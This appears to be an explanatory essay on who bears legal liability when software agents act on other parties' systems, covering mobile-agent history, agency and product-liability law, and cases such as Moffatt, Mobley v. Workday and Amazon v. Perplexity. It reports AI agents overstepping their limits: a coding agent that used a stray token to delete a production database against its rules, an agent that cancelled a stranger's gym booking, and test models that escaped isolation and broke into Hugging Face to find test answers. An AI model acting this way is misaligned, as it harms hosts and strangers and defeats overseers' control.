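# Who answers for a software agent that runs on someone else's system

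## One party's program on another party's machine

A software agent is a program that pursues a task for someone and chooses at least some of its own steps. Often one party writes the agent, another sends it out, and it runs on a third party's computer or online service. Because the sender cannot fully control what happens to the agent there, and the system's owner cannot fully control what it does, it is often unclear who should answer for any harm it causes. People have disagreed about this since the 1990s, when such programs began to travel across networks.

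Heckman and Wobbrock (1999), in *Liability for Autonomous Agent Design*, describe a typical dispute. A consultant who works on network servers uses agents for the preliminary inspection. Once a client has signed a contract, the agents travel to the client's server and return with a profile of it, which the consultant uses to prepare for the job. An agent damages the server, and the client sues. The consultant replies that the damage was beyond the consultant's control and that the agent's developers are at fault.

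The developers are the agent's *maker*, meaning whoever designs and supplies it. The consultant is the *owner*, meaning the person or firm the agent runs for, even if they only hold a licence. The client is the *host*, who controls the computer or service where the agent acts. Anyone else who is harmed, such as a customer whose orders were stored on the damaged server, is a *third party*.

This client had hired the consultant and had some reason to expect a visit, but hosts and owners often have a much weaker connection. In *Security for Mobile Agents*, Farmer, Guttman and Swarup describe a hypothetical agent that a travel agency programs and a customer sends to the servers of two rival airlines, where it compares fares and books a seat. The travel agency is the maker, the customer is the owner, and the airlines are hosts competing for the sale. In many of the most natural uses of such agents,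 they write, "we cannot expect the participants to trust one another."

### Why anyone wanted code to travel

The agents in both stories are *mobile agents*, programs whose code and state move from one computer to another and keep running there. "State" means what the program has worked out so far and, in some systems, the exact point it has reached. Jansen and Karygiannis, in *Mobile Agent Security*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, trace mobile agents back to the 1960s, when people submitted programs to a central computer from remote terminals. Java applets came later and move from a web server to a browser, but they carry no state. In the 1990s, several groups built systems for programs that could move to another computer partway through a job. General Magic, an American company, made Telescript, IBM Japan made Aglets, and Dartmouth College made D'Agents,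 first called Agent Tcl.

The main attraction was that sending a small program uses less network traffic than sending a large amount of data. Gray, Kotz and colleagues measured this with D'Agents in *Mobile Agents* (2000). Their test program queried a distant database of technical reports, broadening each query until it found enough relevant documents. With ordinary remote calls, each query sent 256 bytes and returned 2,048, and the user had no use for most of the intermediate results. An agent that ran its queries at the database took up 1,280 bytes, plus 128 for each query. For fifty queries, remote calls put about 115,000 bytes on the network, while sending the agent took fewer than 8,000, plus any results it sent back.

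Agents could also work while their owner was offline. Someone with a laptop and a bad modem could launch a search, disconnect, and collect the answer later. In another Dartmouth demonstration, soldiers watching a building used portable computers to send agents over wireless links that kept dropping, to query military databases.

Few people outside the laboratories adopted mobile agents. The agents were promoted for their efficiency, but while they generally outperformed ordinary remote calls on slow connections, they did worse on fast ones. Gray and colleagues conceded that no application required mobile agents, since any single job could run as efficiently by conventional means. Milojicic, LaForge and Chauhan (1998), in *Mobile Objects and Agents (MOA)*, reported that mobile agents had acquired a reputation as "the solution searching for the problem" and listed security among the reasons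 for the slow uptake.

The dispute about responsibility arises because the owner can disconnect while the agent works, which is also what made the idea attractive. A disconnected owner cannot see what the agent is doing, and Heckman and Wobbrock point out that there may be no way to call it back. Telescript gave its agents a limited lifespan for this reason. This limits how long a stray agent can do damage, but it does not prevent damage before the agent expires.

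### Three ways to act on someone else's system

Moving the code is one way for one party's program to act on another party's system. The agent can also stay on its owner's or maker's machines and act inside the host's service through the owner's account, as a person with a browser would. Or an outsider can supply a tool or a set of instructions that someone else's agent loads and uses. The agent is then a kind of host, and the outsider's tool is the visitor.

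The parties have quite different powers in each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who can start it | Who can change it | Who can watch it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The code moves to the host's machine | The owner sends it; the host must agree to run it | The maker, before it leaves; the host can alter its data during the visit | The host; the owner sees only what comes back | The host, at any moment; the owner, only if the maker built in a recall or an expiry |
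| (b) The agent runs on the owner's or maker's machines and acts inside the host's service | The owner | The maker, and any company that supplies the AI model | The maker; the owner, as far as the maker shows the steps; the host sees only what reaches its service | The maker, and usually the owner; the host can only shut out the account or the traffic |
| (c) An outsider's tool or instructions go into someone else's agent | The agent's owner, or the agent itself once it has the tool | The outsider, if the tool runs on the outsider's server | The outsider sees requests to the tool; the agent's owner and maker see what comes back | The agent's owner, by removing the tool; the outsider, by withdrawing it |

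The host largely controls a travelling agent, because the agent needs the host's machine to run. Farmer and colleagues note that a host may halt the agent for reasons of its own. The host has much less control over an agent that works through the owner's account, since it can refuse the agent's requests but cannot inspect or pause the program that sends them. A rule that sounds fair for one arrangement, such as "whoever runs the agent should have stopped it", can therefore make a different party responsible in another.

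Today's AI agents mostly follow arrangement (b), with a good deal of (c) mixed in. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents: 12 chat assistants with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents for office work. None of these product types depends on code that moves between hosts. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent visits websites from a hosted virtual computer. Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, runs on the user's own computer. When a user asks its assistant to find something on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to navigate next, according to the court opinion quoted in *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026). The user's computer carries out those instructions, and neither it nor the servers belong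 to Amazon.

In some products, one party can fill two of these roles. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works through a terminal and can edit files on its owner's computer, so the owner and host may be the same person. On HubSpot's Breeze, a business fills in templates to create an agent that works on the business's own records, and HubSpot is both maker and host. Staufer and colleagues call the result a joint product in which neither side can fully control or see the other's contribution. A separate company, the *model maker*, often supplies the underlying AI model. Nearly all of the 30 agents rely on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

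Even the owner's power to stop the agent is less consistent than the table suggests. Of the 30 agents, 20 have a documented way to pause or stop them. Four run autonomously and have none documented. With five, the user cannot easily intervene between giving the task and getting the result.

Agents mostly get the outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets any compatible agent use published tools; 20 of the 30 agents support it. In *How are AI Agents used?*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counted 177,436 such tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. Over the last year of that period, downloads rose from 80,000 to 14 million. Tools that act on other systems, for example by running code or operating a browser, rose from 24% to 65% of monthly downloads in 16 months, while the share of tools that only read or analyse fell. Outsiders'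 instructions can also reach an agent without anyone installing them, through text on a web page that the agent reads.

### Permission, blame and payment

Jansen and Karygiannis define a software agent as a program that "can exercise an individual's or organization's authority". *Authority* here means what somebody has permitted the agent to do, and on another party's system that depends on at least two parties. The consultant authorised the agent to inspect servers, and the client authorised the consultant to work on this server. Either permission might be narrower than the other, or missing.

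*Responsibility* means having to answer for an action, and knowing whether the action was authorized is not enough to assign it. An agent can far exceed its permissions without harming anyone, and it can also do harm while staying within them, such as when an inspection that everyone agreed to crashes a fragile server.

The word also covers three questions: who performed the act, who is to blame for it, and who must pay. In everyday cases the answer to all three is the same person, so people confuse the questions without noticing. In the consultant's case the answers may differ. The agent carried out the damaging steps, and a court might treat them as the consultant's own. The blame may lie with a programmer at the developers' office who left a bug in the code, or with a client who had neglected the server for years. The consultant may still have to pay if the contract includes a promise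 to cover any damage.

Amazon obtained an injunction barring Perplexity's Comet assistant from its site under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US federal law against accessing computers without authorisation. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August 2026. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) explains that the judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers; the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". This identifies who performed the act, but the judges expressly left open whether Perplexity might still be liable for what the assistant does under other laws, including tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongs. In a comment beneath McCarthy's account, the law professor Eric Goldman remarks that if users did the accessing, they are the obvious people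 for Amazon to pursue next. *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the court left its decision in place on 10 September.

### The legal terms

*Liability* is legal responsibility, the duty to compensate someone or undergo punishment. Three bodies of law often come up in arguments about agents.

*Negligence* is liability for failing to take reasonable care. Heckman and Wobbrock, who write mainly about what the maker owes, say that under the general principles of US law an injured party has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, that the harm would not have happened otherwise, that it was of a kind the defendant could reasonably have foreseen, and that no recognised defence applies. One common test of reasonable care weighs the cost of a precaution against the probability of the injury multiplied by its size. For example,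 if a $500 safeguard would have removed a one-in-a-hundred chance of $100,000 in damage, leaving it out was careless because the expected loss was $1,000. Most states also compare the two sides' faults. A victim who bears 90% of the fault recovers 10% of the loss in some states, and nothing in states that set a cut-off at half.

*Strict liability* does not require carelessness. It usually takes the form of product liability, which makes a seller pay for harm from a defective product however careful the seller was. The reasoning is that producers can insure against such losses, or prevent them, more easily than a consumer can prove negligence. When Heckman and Wobbrock wrote, the American version applied to tangible products and not to services, and in most states it did not cover purely financial loss. Mass-market software would probably have qualified, but an agent built to order for one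 consultant might not have. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the European Union has since included software and AI systems in its definition of a product, in a directive that member states must adopt by December 2026.

The *law of agency* is older than computers and uses the word "agent" for a person. It applies when someone, the principal, has a representative act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The representative's acts bind the principal if they fall within the representative's authority. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, use the example of someone who asks a representative to send a document overnight for no more than $100. The instruction names no courier, but the representative has implied authority to pick a sensible one. According to *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, from a standard summary of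 American law, authority depends on what the principal conveyed "as reasonably understood by the agent". A principal who gave no such permission can still be bound if the principal's words or conduct led an outsider to believe that the representative had it and the outsider reasonably relied on that belief. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), principals who want to avoid being bound typically argue that the person was never their representative, or that the representative exceeded their authority.

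These rules fit software imperfectly, even with the owner treated as principal. Unlike a human representative, a program does not agree to do the job, and it is hard to say what it "reasonably understood". The larger difficulty is deciding who bears the loss when a program overspends. Riedl and Desai explain that if a human representative spends $150 on the courier and the law treats the excess as unauthorised, the representative owes the principal $50. A program cannot repay the $50, so the loss has to fall on the owner, the maker, the host or the other party to the deal.

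## The view that the owner who sends the agent answers for it

The consultant whose agent damaged a client's server wanted the developers to answer for it. The simplest response is that the consultant should answer, having sent the agent. The consultant chose the job, gave it to a program and would have benefited from the time saved if nothing had gone wrong. If the consultant had crashed the server by typing the same commands by hand, nobody would have looked for another defendant. It would be odd for the client to lose the right to compensation because a program entered the commands instead.

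Incentives also support holding the owner responsible. Only the owner decides how often to send an agent, for which jobs and with which passwords. Suppose an agent saves its owner $20 a week but does an average of $50 a week in damage to strangers. An owner who has to pay for the damage will stop using the agent, but one who doesn't will carry on, leaving owner and strangers together $30 a week worse off. The owner is often also the easiest party to find, because the agent acts under the owner's name or account and the victim may not know who wrote it.

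The comparison with doing the job by hand works for the task, which the owner chose, but is weaker for the steps that the agent chooses. These may include steps that the owner would have refused to take or wouldn't have known how to take. Whether the owner answers for them depends partly on whether the law treats the agent as the owner's tool or representative.

### Tool or representative

If the agent is a tool, whatever it does is the owner's own act. The Ninth Circuit reasoned this way when it held that users, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. A tool has no authority to exceed, so its owner can't disown what it does by saying that it went beyond its authority. The owner may still not have to pay, because a negligence claim requires proof of carelessness. For example, a driver who hits the car in front because well-maintained brakes failed was not necessarily careless.

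A representative, unlike a tool, has authority and can exceed it. Suppose a traveller tells an agent to buy one airline seat for at most $400, and it buys two at $450 each. If the agent is a tool, the traveller has bought two seats, just as if the traveller had clicked the wrong button. If it is a representative, it exceeded its authority, and the airline needs some further reason to hold the traveller to the deal.

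The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz lists ways the airline might argue that the traveller is bound by the purchase. The permissions that the traveller set in the software may have been wider than the spoken instruction, and settings count as express authority. A traveller who has repeatedly let the agent make this kind of purchase without stepping in may have given it implied authority. The airline could also argue that the traveller made the purchase look approved, for example by saving a payment card for the agent to use. And a traveller who learns of the purchase and takes the flight anyway has *ratified* it, meaning accepted an unauthorised act afterwards.

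For contracts, then, the two theories often give the same result, but they differ when the other side knew the agent's limit. An airline that had seen the $400 cap could not reasonably have believed that the agent was free to spend $900. On the tool theory, the purchase is still the traveller's own act, and the traveller would have to rely on whatever relief contract law gives for obvious mistakes.

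Treating the agent as a representative and treating it as a tool differ further when it harms a stranger. Apparent authority protects people who relied on what the owner said or did, and someone whose files an agent deletes has not relied on anything. For harm, the law of agency has another rule, *respondeat superior*, under which employers answer for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even when the employer had forbidden the act. A court that treated a program like an employee could make even a careful owner pay, if it could explain how a program commits a wrong. A court that treated the program as a tool would usually ask whether the owner had been careful. So an owner who calls the agent a representative, to argue that it exceeded its authority, may face a stricter rule than the one for tools.

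The representative can also be a company. Workday supplies employers with AI tools that screen job applicants. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US federal court let discrimination claims against Workday go ahead on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. Treating a company as the representative avoids one difficulty, since a company can agree to do a job and repay a loss, and a program can't. But it also makes the supplier a defendant, alongside the owner or in the owner's place.

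Both theories get harder to apply when agents recruit other agents. In a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan describes one company's coordinating agent handing part of a task to a second company's agent, which calls on a third. The owner authorised the first agent, but no human chose the other two, and the owner may not know they took part. A supporter of owner responsibility can reply that a person who hires a builder also accepts that the builder will bring in an electrician. But the homeowner can ask who the electrician is, while exchanges between agents, Srinivasan notes, typically leave little or no record.

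### Contracts that no human read

Contract law dealt with part of this problem before today's AI agents existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute, has been adopted by nearly every US state. Its term "electronic agent" covers any program that starts an action or responds to a message without a person reviewing it. Under section 14, two such programs can make a contract even if nobody knew what they were doing or looked at the terms. A program and a person can also make one. The traveller therefore can't escape the booking just by saying that no human saw it.

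Section 14 does not settle what happens when the program departs from its instructions, and leaves the terms of the deal to ordinary contract law. In the official comments, the drafters called an electronic agent a tool of the person who uses it and expected that person to be responsible for the results. They were thinking of programs that follow preset rules. They also thought programs might one day act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt.

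Another part of the Act lets people undo some mistakes they make while dealing with someone else's program. A person who types 100 instead of 10, for example, can undo the order if the program offered no chance to correct the mistake and the person acts promptly. This rule does not help an owner whose own agent enters the 100.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) went further in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no force until a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose. The owner can't avoid this just because the result was unexpected. Under an optional article, however, the other side may not rely on an action that the owner could not reasonably have expected, if the other side knew or should have known this. If an airline's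 website accepted one holidaymaker's order for 4,000 seats, the article might release the airline from the sale, but it probably wouldn't if the website sold two seats instead of one.

These are good rules for deciding who has bought what. They don't help the consultant's client, whose complaint is about a broken server, or a stranger who never dealt with the agent.

### The defence that the agent did it

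An owner who has to answer for damage might say that the agent did it on its own. The best-known attempt at something like this defence failed in Canada in 2024. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to a grandmother's funeral, and the chatbot on Air Canada's website said that Moffatt could pay full fare and claim the airline's bereavement discount afterwards. But Air Canada's policy required passengers to apply before flying, and the airline refused the discount. Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

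The tribunal introduced the phrase "a separate legal entity" to describe Air Canada's argument about its chatbot, though news reports often attribute it to the airline. According to Lerners, a Canadian law firm, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal replied that this in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or from a chatbot. Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, reports that the tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages. With fees and other sums, the airline owed $812.02.

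*Moffatt* is weak support for a general rule. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for private-law scholars, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem "rather superficially". The tribunal found Air Canada negligent for not taking reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so it did not have to decide whether a careful owner would be liable. The chatbot was also answering questions on Air Canada's own website, so the airline was both owner and host. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, described the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on people's liability for automated tools they had programmed in advance.

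California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted as AB 316 and in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The Assembly passed the bill by 70 votes to 1. In its analysis of the bill, *AB 316* (2025), the California Senate Rules Committee knew of no defendant who had won with this argument, and gave *Moffatt* as an example of an attempt. The law firm Baker Botts thinks courts would probably have reached the same result without the statute, but the bill's sponsors did not want to wait decades for litigation to settle the question.

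The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill would also keep out legitimate evidence. They wrote that a court might read it as barring any evidence about how the AI behaved, even if it was relevant to who caused the harm. The Senate amended the bill in September 2025, and the final text still lets a defendant argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was partly or wholly at fault.

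Under AB 316, an owner can no longer argue that the agent acted on its own, but can still argue that they could not have foreseen what it would do. Both arguments can rest on the same facts, so courts will have to decide how different they are. AB 316 also applies to makers as much as to owners, so it supports the view that some person or company must answer for an AI system, but not necessarily the owner. When agents from three companies cause harm together, as Srinivasan points out, none of the three can blame the AI, but the statute does not settle which of them must answer.

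Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has taken a similar position without a new law. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports his remarks at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. Ferguson promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He said that when somebody tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that when AI companies had claimed that a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed that it had done what someone told it to do.

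The remarks do not bind courts, and they were aimed more at AI companies' excuses than at consumers'. But in 2024, as a commissioner, Ferguson dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He argued that a supplier should be liable only if it knows or has reason to know that the customer will use the product to break the law. The FTC set the Rytr order aside in December 2025, and Holland & Knight (2026) read the decision as a sign that the agency will not restrict AI tools merely because someone could misuse them. Under that approach, whoever gave the instructions remains mostly responsible.

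But agents don't always follow instructions. Brinsa describes an incident in late April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. A coding agent that was having trouble with its credentials looked in a file unrelated to its task and found an access token that worked with PocketOS's cloud provider. With this token, it deleted the storage volume that held the production database. The deletion took about nine seconds and also destroyed the backups. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, and the agent broke them, so it is hard to describe the agent as a tool doing what it was told. On the other hand, somebody had left a token that could delete live data where the agent could reach it, and an owner who gives careful instructions can still be careless about access.

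### A place in a full fitness class

The most useful test case so far is a small one from Australia. *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot* (Tidy, 2026) describes how Andrew Bird, of Melbourne, used OpenClaw, software that lets people give tasks to an AI model by chat message, to book places in an often overbooked pilates class. The agent got him into classes months ahead, which the gym's rules did not allow, and told him how. Bird then asked whether it could move him up the waiting list for another class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tried cancelling the reservation of the person at the top of the list, which worked, and reported that Bird had moved from fourth to third.

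Bird asked the agent to undo this, but it couldn't. He then had it write a security report to warn the gym's side about the flaw. This happened in April 2026, and the press reported it in August.

The story rests largely on Bird's own account. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* notes that many readers were sceptical because he works in a business that sells AI products. He has since deleted his blog post about it and declined to speak to the BBC. The Australian government took the reports seriously enough to issue advice the day Tidy's article appeared.

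Bird says he never intended to cancel anyone's place, and his attempt to reverse the cancellation fits with that. His intent matters for blame and would probably matter to a criminal court, but it doesn't settle whether he should pay, because negligence doesn't require an intention to harm.

Bird could have foreseen more when he made his second request than when he made his first. Someone who asks software to book a gym class has little reason to expect a break-in. But by the time Bird asked about the waiting list, the agent had told him that it had got round the gym's limits. He could move up the list only if somebody ahead of him left or lost their place. He may not have guessed that the agent would delete a stranger's reservation, but he had good reason to think that it might not wait for a place to open. The agent's earlier message about the limits counts most against him, and the short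 version of the story, in which a man asks for a class and his agent hacks the gym, leaves it out.

He could also have prevented it fairly easily, by asking the agent to explain its plan before acting or by not making the second request. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber-security agency, advises individuals to review and approve what agents do, particularly when other users may be affected. The common test of reasonable care weighs the burden of a precaution against the expected loss, and a few seconds of checking is a very small burden. But the expected loss was also low, and PocketOS's experience suggests that a written instruction would not have been certain to prevent it.

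The two theories give different results here. If the agent is a tool, the cancellation counts as Bird's own act, and a claim against him would depend on whether he was careless. If it is a representative, cancelling a stranger's place was probably outside its authority, since no sensible assistant would take a question about a waiting list as permission to do that. Bird also tried to reverse the cancellation rather than ratify it. His position on the early bookings is weaker, because an owner who learns that an agent broke the rules to get something, and keeps it, comes close to ratifying what the agent did.

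Other people besides Bird could have stopped this. Any customer with some technical skill could have used the same hole in the booking system. Niusha Shafiabady, an IT professor at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that the AI had not created the flaw but had found it faster than a human would. Shafiabady also criticised OpenClaw for giving a model tools and web access without strong guardrails. These are arguments for other people to pay a share, but they don't show that Bird should pay nothing.

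### Owners who cannot supervise

The main objection to making the owner answer is that most people who will use such agents, unlike Bird, don't work with AI for a living. The Australian Signals Directorate tells individuals to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but booking an exercise class looks like such a task. The Directorate also recommends that a person approve the agent's actions, but an owner who checks every step loses much of the benefit of having an agent. Staufer and colleagues found that with some products the owner can't easily step in between giving the task and getting the result. Some agents can also follow instructions that a stranger has planted on a web page.

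Insurance is also a problem, because a household has no way to estimate how often its agent will do something harmful or how large the bill could be. A company with millions of users sees many more failures and can spread the cost across those users. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Anat Lior argues that the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that companies that host or deploy the models should share it when their choices contribute to the harm.

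Supporters of owner responsibility reply that the owner can pay the victim and then recover the money from the maker. They add that owners who expect to pay first will choose agents more carefully. The legislator who wrote AB 316 also argued that the bill would encourage people to vet AI products before using them. The choice of product does seem to matter. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from the top laboratories will usually refuse to do what Bird's agent did.

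This reply works reasonably well for businesses, because two companies with lawyers can negotiate the terms. A firm can demand that its supplier *indemnify* it, or promise to cover its losses, if the agent acts without authorisation. According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, suppliers push back by disclaiming liability, capping damages or requiring the customer to keep a human in charge.

A consumer can only accept the supplier's terms or go without. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current US law, so an owner who sues the maker without a contractual promise to rely on may have to prove negligence. Few people would bring such a case over a gym class, and a consumer facing a bill large enough to justify one might be bankrupt before the case ended. OpenClaw is free, open-source software, so Bird had not bought the program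 from anyone.

The case for owner responsibility is much stronger for a company that picks, configures and profits from an agent than for a person who downloads one to avoid a chore. Australia's government seems to be focusing on AI companies rather than users. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* reported in November 2026 that ministers were considering making it a crime for an AI company to fail to take reasonable precautions against its models doing harm.

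## The view that the maker answers for what it built

Andrew Bird could have asked his agent for its plan before it moved him up the waiting list, but he couldn't have redesigned the agent. Only a maker can rewrite an agent's code or retrain the model inside it, and the change can then reach every copy. A maker can also test an agent in thousands of artificial situations before anyone relies on it, while an owner usually finds a flaw when it does damage.

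In September 2026 Anthropic published measurements that suggest how much the maker's choices matter. Some of its Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests, so the company rebuilt one of the incidents as a simulation and tested several models in it. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two later models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. That rate is still high, and Anthropic is cautious about applying the results outside the simulation. But no owner could have built the safer models, or known to choose them unless somebody had measured the difference.

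Makers can also spread the cost. If an agent with two million subscribers does $10 million of damage a year, its maker can cover that by charging each subscriber $5 more a year. A rival whose agent does half the damage could charge less, which gives makers a reason to compete on safety. If the maker doesn't pay, a few unlucky hosts and strangers do, and the agent's price leaves out the damage it causes.

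### What a careful maker owes

Heckman and Wobbrock wrote their 1999 article to show agent designers how they might end up in court. A designer who writes an agent to collect bank customers' PINs has probably committed a crime before anyone runs it. Carelessness is more common, and the general test of negligence has some awkward consequences for makers.

The standard of care rises as the technology improves, so precautions that were good enough for primitive agents won't be good enough for advanced ones. A designer also can't rely on an industry custom that has stopped being reasonable. Heckman and Wobbrock add that if courts come to regard agent design as a profession, designers will owe the care of a competent professional, which is more than a reasonable person would owe.

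But a designer owes this care only to people whom carelessness could foreseeably endanger. In one of the paper's examples, a designer leaves a prototype on a computer in a restricted office, with a "DO NOT TOUCH" sign. A burglar breaks in and runs it, and it does considerable damage. The designer probably owes the victims nothing, because nobody could reasonably have foreseen the burglary.

The kind of harm must also be foreseeable, though its size need not be. If a faulty agent makes a sleeping laptop beep loudly and the beep startles someone into dropping it, the designer may have to pay. The designer is probably not liable if the beep sets off an avalanche in the Alps.

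Warnings give the maker some protection. Suppose a booklet tells users that an agent may erase the hard drive of a particular brand of computer. In most states, a user who reads and understands the warning but installs the agent on that brand anyway can't recover the loss from the maker. But the user accepted that risk only for their own machine. If the agent then erases a host's drive, the maker can't claim that the host accepted a risk described in a booklet it never saw.

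Heckman and Wobbrock expected autonomy to shift blame from users to designers. People normally blame the driver when a car drives straight into a wall, but an agent's user doesn't steer it and can't be expected to understand everything it does. Since courts had not accepted the excuse that a computer did it, a user facing a claim would look for someone else to blame, most obviously the designer. Mobility strengthens the user's case, because the agent may work out of sight on a distant machine, often with all of its user's access rights.

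They advised designers to keep people in charge of anything that calls for judgement. They would let an agent cut the power when a machine exceeds 120 kilometres an hour, because that is a clear standard, but not buy fabric "if it will look attractive". They also suggested that an agent arriving at a protected site should ask its owner for the password, so that the owner could decide whether it should go in. They wrote that where users can't understand what an agent can do and how it decides, "the law is likely to assign the designer responsibility".

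Few of today's makers could follow this advice and still have much to sell, because people buy AI agents largely to make the fuzzy decisions that Heckman and Wobbrock wanted to leave to humans. Selling such an agent isn't always negligent, since agents have improved since 1999. But a maker that advertises an agent's judgement will find it hard to argue that the customer should have known not to trust it.

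### Three kinds of defect

Even under strict product liability, the victim has to prove a defect. Heckman and Wobbrock describe three kinds.

A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from what the maker intended, as when a disk duplicator produces a flawed copy of an agent. A *warning defect* is a failure to tell people about a danger they wouldn't otherwise notice. A *design defect* is an undue risk in a product that was made as intended. Most US states recognise a design defect if the maker could have removed the risk without seriously reducing the product's usefulness. Some instead recognise one if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and a few accept either test.

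Copies of software are normally identical, so manufacturing defects should be rare and most claims against an agent's maker will concern its design. Strict liability loses much of its advantage in these claims, because a victim needs much the same evidence to show that a safer design was possible as to prove negligence. Someone who lost a place in a pilates class would need an expert to explain how the maker could have trained a large AI model differently without making it worse at other tasks.

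In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) suggests treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. The victim could then compare the agent with what its maker had meant to build, and would not have to devise a better design. This would help when a maker meant to include examples of some situation but failed to, and would help less when nobody had thought of the situation, because the agent would then match the maker's intentions.

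Herbosch argues more broadly that existing liability law needs to be refined for AI agents, not replaced. It can be hard to prove that an AI system caused a harm, but courts have found ways to deal with a similar difficulty when patients who might have got worse anyway sue their doctors. Herbosch also distinguishes people who choose to rely on an agent from those who have no say, such as a hospital patient who doesn't know that an AI system is involved in their treatment. The consultant's client is somewhere in between, because the client chose the consultant but not the agent.

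### Europe's new rules

The European Union has changed its product liability law more than the United States has. Directive 2024/2853 added software to the definition of a product and covers products that makers put on the market after 9 December 2026. The maker of a defective component is also liable, which could include the company that made the model inside an agent.

Several of the directive's provisions suit AI agents. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider the product's ability to keep learning after the sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, and the victim shows that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused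 the harm, the court can presume that this was so.

But the directive protects only individuals. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, and it excludes property and data used for business. The consultant's client, a company with a broken server, would get nothing under it, and neither would PocketOS, which lost its production database. Bird's stranger lost a place in a class, which the directive does not cover. The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which might include OpenClaw itself.

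The AI Liability Directive, a second European proposal, would have helped some of these victims. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to deal with claims based on fault. It would have let victims, including companies, demand evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases courts would have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. If someone else's agent wrecks a European business's server, the business therefore still depends on its contracts and its country's ordinary law of fault.

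### When the customer hands over the decision

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the American discrimination case, Derek Mobley sued the maker of hiring software without claiming that the software was defective. He had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

Workday argued that it merely supplied software and that the employers made the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, but allowed the claim that it was the employers' agent in the legal sense. Mobley alleged that employers had handed Workday a traditional part of hiring, deciding whom to reject. An employer who sorts applicants with a spreadsheet has not handed that decision to the spreadsheet's maker. In May 2025 Lin let the age-discrimination claim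 go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. These rulings allowed the applicants to sue Workday but did not decide whether its tools discriminated.

This reasoning seems to fit AI agents well, since the more an agent decides, the less it resembles a spreadsheet. It is also in tension with the Ninth Circuit's decision that Perplexity's assistant was its user's tool. But US discrimination statutes expressly cover an employer's agents, and the general law about broken servers has no such provision. *Mobley* is therefore a useful precedent where a statute makes a decision the customer's duty and the customer has delegated it to a supplier, but it is less useful to a host whose machine has crashed.

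### Break-ins that no customer ordered

From July to September 2026, four large AI companies disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' systems during tests in which no customer had given the agents a task.

OpenAI was running an internal test of its models' ability to exploit software flaws. It had left off the safeguards it uses in its public products to measure the models' full abilities (OpenAI, 2026). The models got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's solutions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed".

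Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm three days later, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day. But an OpenAI team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp what this meant, and the tests resumed.

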